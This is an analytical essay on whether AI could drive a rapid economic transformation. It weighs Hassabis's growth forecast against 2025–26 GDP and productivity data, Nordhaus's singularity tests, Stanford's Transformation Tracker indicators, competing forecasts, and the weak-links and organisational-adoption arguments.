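If Amodei is right about medicine, slowing AI down would lead to more deaths. Suppose that over a century, medical progress steadily raised the number of deaths prevented each year from zero to a million. It would prevent 50 million deaths in that century. If the same progress took only a decade and the yearly number then stayed at a million, it would prevent 95 million. Progress ten times as fast would prevent only 1.9 times as many deaths over the century, but that is still 45 million more.

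Rules meant to prevent harm can slow useful inventions. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo that found patents on medical implants fell 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. The fall doesn't show how many patients went without a better implant, or how many avoided a dangerous one.

Adão and his co-authors find that people also gain less from a new technology when workers are slow to move into the jobs it creates, because consumption rises later and most of the benefit goes to future generations. In their model, the welfare loss from a slow transition falls by a third when existing workers can switch jobs much more easily. Better training might recover that loss, but slowing the technology down wouldn't.

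We can compare the benefit of speed with the output lost to the job queue. Suppose a transformation raises output by two-thirds, roughly as much as British GDP per person rose between 1760 and 1860. At a 3% discount rate, getting that gain over ten years instead of a hundred is worth about 12 years of starting output. If the economy loses an average worker's starting output for each stranded worker, the queue reduces that benefit by about 2 years of starting output. The benefit of speed exceeds the loss whenever the eventual gain is more than about 11% of starting output. If the stranded 20% never worked again, the gain would need to be more than about 32%.

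A transformation ten times the size of the Industrial Revolution would easily pass either test. But the sum treats a pound as equally valuable to everyone. The stranded workers might lose nearly all their income, while most of the gains go to people whose jobs were never at risk. The winners could afford to compensate these workers many times over, and Hassabis's "universal basic provision" would be one way to do it. But faster growth doesn't make governments pass the necessary laws any sooner.

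The calculation also leaves out the risk of human extinction. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, the economist Charles Jones has modelled whether faster growth from AI is worth a small chance of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, even an enormous rise in income can't justify much risk.

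## Does the economy of 2025 and 2026 show a transition at this pace?

The economy of 2025 and 2026 does not show a transition at this pace. American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and economists' wider indicators show no clear break either. But an accelerating transition would look much like this for its first two or three years, so the figures rule out only a transition in which very fast growth has already begun.

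In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis says that when economists ask him where AI is in GDP, he repeats his forecast. He could instead name a date by which AI should show up in GDP.

### How much would show in the first years?

In the mildest version of the forecast, AI raises income sixfold in ten years. At an even pace, income would grow 20% a year, or 4.7% a quarter, which would be obvious to everyone.

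For illustration, if growth starts at 2% a year, the usual American rate, and each year's rate is 1.5 times the previous year's, income rises about 6.6-fold over the decade. That is slightly more than the forecast requires.

| Year | Growth that year | Income at the end (start = 1) | Share of the decade's gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.02 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 1.10 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.29 | 5% |
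| 7 | 23% | 1.83 | 15% |
| 9 | 51% | 3.70 | 49% |
| 10 | 77% | 6.55 | 100% |

After three years, income is 10% higher than at the start, compared with 6% if growth had stayed at 2%. An economist could easily attribute the difference to an upswing in the business cycle. Nearly three-quarters of the gain comes in the last two years.

If the decade began with the Stanford talk in May 2026, growth on this path would reach 10% in 2030–31. If it begins when AGI arrives, say in 2029, growth would reach 10% in 2033–34. Growth of about 2% in 2035 would therefore be strong evidence against either timetable. A steeper curve could reach 10% later, but it would require growth in the final year to exceed this path's 77%, which is already hard to picture.

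Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, proposed a similar test in February 2025 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He dismissed AGI milestones that companies declare for themselves, and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. He called this the kind of growth an industrial revolution brings, but during the original one, British output grew only about 1.6% a year in the early 19th century, and output per person grew far less. China's economy grew at close to 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries.

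Growth of 10% a year is still a good threshold, because no rich economy has sustained anything like it. In the example, growth passes 10% in the fifth year, when 95% of the gain is yet to come.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the official revision reported in *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter* (Revell, 2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis had first estimated 3.4% in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that a full year at the same pace would produce, so the economy grew about 1.1% in those three months.

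One quarter of strong growth is weak evidence of a transition at this pace, because growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. The chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows a growth rate of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

Some of the growth also comes from building AI rather than from AI making the rest of the economy more productive. Investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and investment in software at 9.6%, according to first estimates reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). A data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whatever its computers are later used for. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), points out that much of the equipment is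 imported. GDP counts only domestic production, so the net contribution of AI investment varies a lot from quarter to quarter and shrinks when imports surge.

Output per hour is more likely to show the effects of using AI. Its yearly rise was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The annual rate for the third quarter alone was 3.6%, but Mutikani warns in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that the quarterly figures are volatile.

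The longer comparison is more encouraging. Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But the period of faster growth began three years before ChatGPT's release, and the earlier period includes the financial crisis, so AI can't explain all of the difference and may explain very little of it.

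Soto and colleagues compared industries that can use AI heavily, such as finance and information, with industries like construction and hotels. If AI were raising productivity, the first group should be pulling ahead. Productivity does seem to grow faster in that group, but the trends in both groups have stayed much the same over time. The gains found in experiments may not show up in these trends partly because experiments measure single tasks. A programmer who writes code in half the time may still wait as long as before for someone to approve it.

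They conclude that the evidence fits a "buildout phase" and add that productivity gains from earlier technologies of this importance came years after the investment. They would take a widening gap between industries exposed to AI and those that are not as one sign that the next phase had begun.

The clearest change so far is in employment among young workers. In an August 2026 revision published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find no widespread displacement, but they estimate a 19% employment gap for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other researchers dispute how much of that gap was caused by AI.

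### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus, the economist who measured the price of light, worked out what else should change if machines were about to take over as the source of growth. He used the term "economic singularity" for the point after which improvements in computing feed on one another and growth rises rapidly. To estimate when this might happen, he set the threshold at growth of 20% a year, the same rate as in the mildest version of Hassabis's forecast.

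His argument depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their use of machines relative to workers when wages rise 1% compared with the cost of machines. If it is above 1 and machines keep improving, owners of machines take an ever larger share of income. In the end workers hardly limit production at all, and the model reduces to:

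growth of output = h + s × (Y ÷ K)

Here h is the yearly improvement in machines, s is the share of output that people invest, Y is output and K is the stock of machines. As machines improve, each one produces more, so Y ÷ K keeps rising and growth has no upper limit.

Explosive growth can take a long time to begin. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, machines that improved 10% a year and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, and growth exploded only after about 70 years. Wages exploded too, even though workers' share of income fell almost to zero.

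He then applied six tests to American data that ran to about 2015. The last column shows which tests the Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept in its own set of indicators.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace workers easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 | Dropped: hard to estimate reliably |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Kept |
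| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about a century from the threshold | Kept |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes, but over a century from the threshold | Kept |
| Productivity growth that official statistics miss is rising | No | Dropped: no regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The most striking new data on the tests he marked positive concern capital's share of income. The Tribune reports that labour's share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

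That leaves about 47% for everyone else. Nordhaus expected growth to pass 20% a year when this share passed 80%. On his trend of 0.47 percentage points a year, the share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. The same trend gives about 45% for 2026, so by this rough calculation the American economy is about four years ahead of it.

### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its AI Economic Indicators on 10 June 2026. They include the Transformation Tracker, first called the Takeoff Tracker, which follows twelve American data series that should rise if AI were starting to drive explosive growth. The ratings below come from the 1 July update in the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

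| Series | Why AI-driven growth would raise it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | A shortage of workers no longer limits production | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | The same labour and equipment produce more | Neutral |
| Output per hour, growth | Machines do more of the work | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Capital earns more, and people who expect to be rich save less | Mild |
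| Capital's share of income | Production shifts from workers to machines | Strong |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, including all suppliers | Machines increasingly make machines | Neutral |
| The highest such share in any industry | As above | Neutral |
| Computing and similar equipment, as a share of business equipment | AI runs on chips | Mild |
| Software, as a share of software and research | AI is software | Mild |
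| Software and research, as a share of business assets | Ideas and code matter more than buildings | Strong |
| Energy use, growth | More machines need more power | Neutral |
| Electricity generation, growth | As above | Mild |

That makes six neutral ratings, four mild and two strong. The earlier count of seven, three and two, which still appears in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), was for May. The counts differ because the lab rated the interest rate neutral at the launch and now rates it mild. It still describes the rate as elevated but not decisively unusual, and still sees "no decisive evidence of transformation" overall.

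The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound because of how the lab grades the series. For each one, it fits a trend to the years up to 2019 and simulates the range of values to expect if the series had stayed at its 2010 level. A recent value above 95% of the simulated ones counts as strong evidence, and one between 80% and 95% counts as mild. A series that has climbed steadily since the 1990s will therefore pass the test just by continuing to climb. Both strong series are of this kind, and the lab says they are continuing their historical upward trends. The lab chose this baseline deliberately because it wants to count persistence as evidence, but a trend that has persisted since before 2010 isn't evidence about ChatGPT.

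If nothing had changed since 2010, about a fifth of the series, or two or three of the twelve, would still be rated mild or better by chance. Six actually were, but the series overlap so much that they aren't really twelve separate tests.

The interest rate deserves more attention than the other indicators because it should move before the growth arrives. In the simplest textbook model, the real interest rate rises by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. If savers expected income to grow 20% a year for a decade, real rates would be near 20%. The Federal Reserve's benchmark rate was 3.75% to 4% in late 2026, before subtracting inflation. Savers may be wrong not to expect such growth, or they may expect it but doubt that they will get a share of it.

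### Forecasts from 0.1 points to 30%

*If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) compared widely differing growth forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. ARK Invest, an investment manager, thought total annual growth of 7% plausible, and the research group Epoch AI suggested it could exceed 20% once certain conditions were met. Harford calculated that people who become parents at 30 could expect their children to be eight times richer than themselves if growth were 7% a year, and about 500 times richer if it were 20%.

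More recent work has widened the range, mostly at the top:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points added to yearly productivity growth over a decade | AI profitably takes over only about 5% of tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points added | A similar calculation with more generous inputs |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Automation continues as it has since 1950 |
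| ARK Invest | 7% growth | Several new technologies succeed together |
| Jones, fast case | 13% growth by 2040 | Machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have |
| Epoch AI | Over 20% growth | AI can do most human work and helps to improve itself |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% growth by 2040 | Automation comes earlier than Jones allows |

Acemoglu's number dates from 2024. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that Acemoglu has since said recent advances make him more worried about near-term disruption. Acemoglu did not give a new growth figure.

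Hassabis's claim requires average annual growth of 20% to 27% over ten years, and only the last two forecasts in the table are on that scale. Harford doubts all such numbers. American growth fell after 1970, although an economist in the late 1960s could have predicted that it was about to double by pointing to a growing population, booming universities and computers that helped to design better computers.

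AI could be contributing to growth even if the growth rate stayed the same. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) suggests that electricity, engines and the internet may each have kept American growth from slowing below its usual 2%, and that AI may do the same. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make the most detailed recent case for slow growth. Their "weak links" are the bottlenecks that Benjamin Jones described in 2021. By the same formula, if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks, output would be multiplied by s^(1/ρ), where s is the share of GDP that comes from all the other tasks and ρ measures substitution between tasks. Their preferred value of ρ is about −2.3, so bottlenecks hold output back even more than in Benjamin Jones's version.

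Software is about 2% of GDP, so even at a more generous ρ of −1, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only 2%. The paper treats the jobs that someone could do remotely on a computer as roughly half of all paid work. At its preferred value of ρ, unlimited output from that half would raise GDP by less than a fifth. By the same formula, a sixfold rise would require infinite productivity in more than 98% of the economy.

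Computers are the best evidence for this. Charles Jones observes that a phone today holds 100 million times as many transistors as a comparable device did in the early 1970s. Yet information technology has made up only about 3% to 4.5% of American national income since the mid-1980s, because prices fell as fast as quantities rose.

Jones's model with Tonetti still predicts accelerating growth, since automation helps people find new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If automation continues as it has since 1950, the acceleration takes generations, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. About a month after the March 2026 draft,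 Jones presented slides that raised the growth forecast for 2040 to 13%.

The fast case begins with growth above 4% a year, about double the recent growth rate of American productivity. So far, the data look more like the slow case.

Jones and Tonetti rely on a shaky estimate of how many tasks firms had automated in each period. They got it from ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. Using that estimate, they find that freezing automation at its 1950 level would have eliminated at least 87% of later productivity growth. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, machines might improve as little as 0.1 percentage points a year faster than workers, rather than at least 3.6. They also mark the draft as preliminary.

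Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to weak links. But the two sides could agree about weak links and still disagree about timing. Bayesian Investor reaches 30% mainly by assuming that automation arrives sooner. In Jones's own model, growth explodes once the last weak links are gone, so the outcome depends heavily on whether and when AI and robots can do the final few percent of tasks.

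Jones disagrees with Hassabis mostly about speed. He expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and says growth could explode, "but slowly!" He points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the robot-car race of 2005. If the transition took thirty years, its rate would be about 33 times that of the Industrial Revolution instead of 100 times, even if AI were ten times the size.

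Charles Jones doesn't think the dangers will take that long to arrive. Production depends on every task in a chain, so someone can do damage by disrupting just one. He notes that an AI that is superhuman at writing software might add little to GDP while other tasks limit production, but a criminal could already use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Slow GDP growth is therefore weak evidence that AI's harms are far off.

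### How fast can organisations change?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan identify a different constraint on the pace in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which make up much of the work inside a company.

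The adoption figures mostly suggest a slower transition. Soto and colleagues find that more American firms use AI each year, especially large ones, but surveys suggest that most use it lightly. Fitting an AI system into a company's own software and procedures is expensive, though nobody has good data on the cost. Surveys collected by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab generally show personal and workplace use rising, but some recent ones show workplace use falling.

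One good reply is that a company has to reorganise around a tool that does a third of someone's job, but may not have to change much to use an AI that does the whole job. New companies also have no old procedures to change. Another good reply is that the feedback loop in AI research depends on a handful of laboratories, which adopt their own products immediately. They could automate their research while the average insurance company was still running a pilot scheme.

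Neither reply has much support in the data yet, and the second explains fast progress in AI better than fast growth in GDP, since the insurance company still has to put the result to use. But the adoption data come from systems that mostly needed people to work alongside them. The data are decent evidence about the next two or three years, but much weaker evidence about a system that could do the whole job, which Hassabis's forecast assumes.
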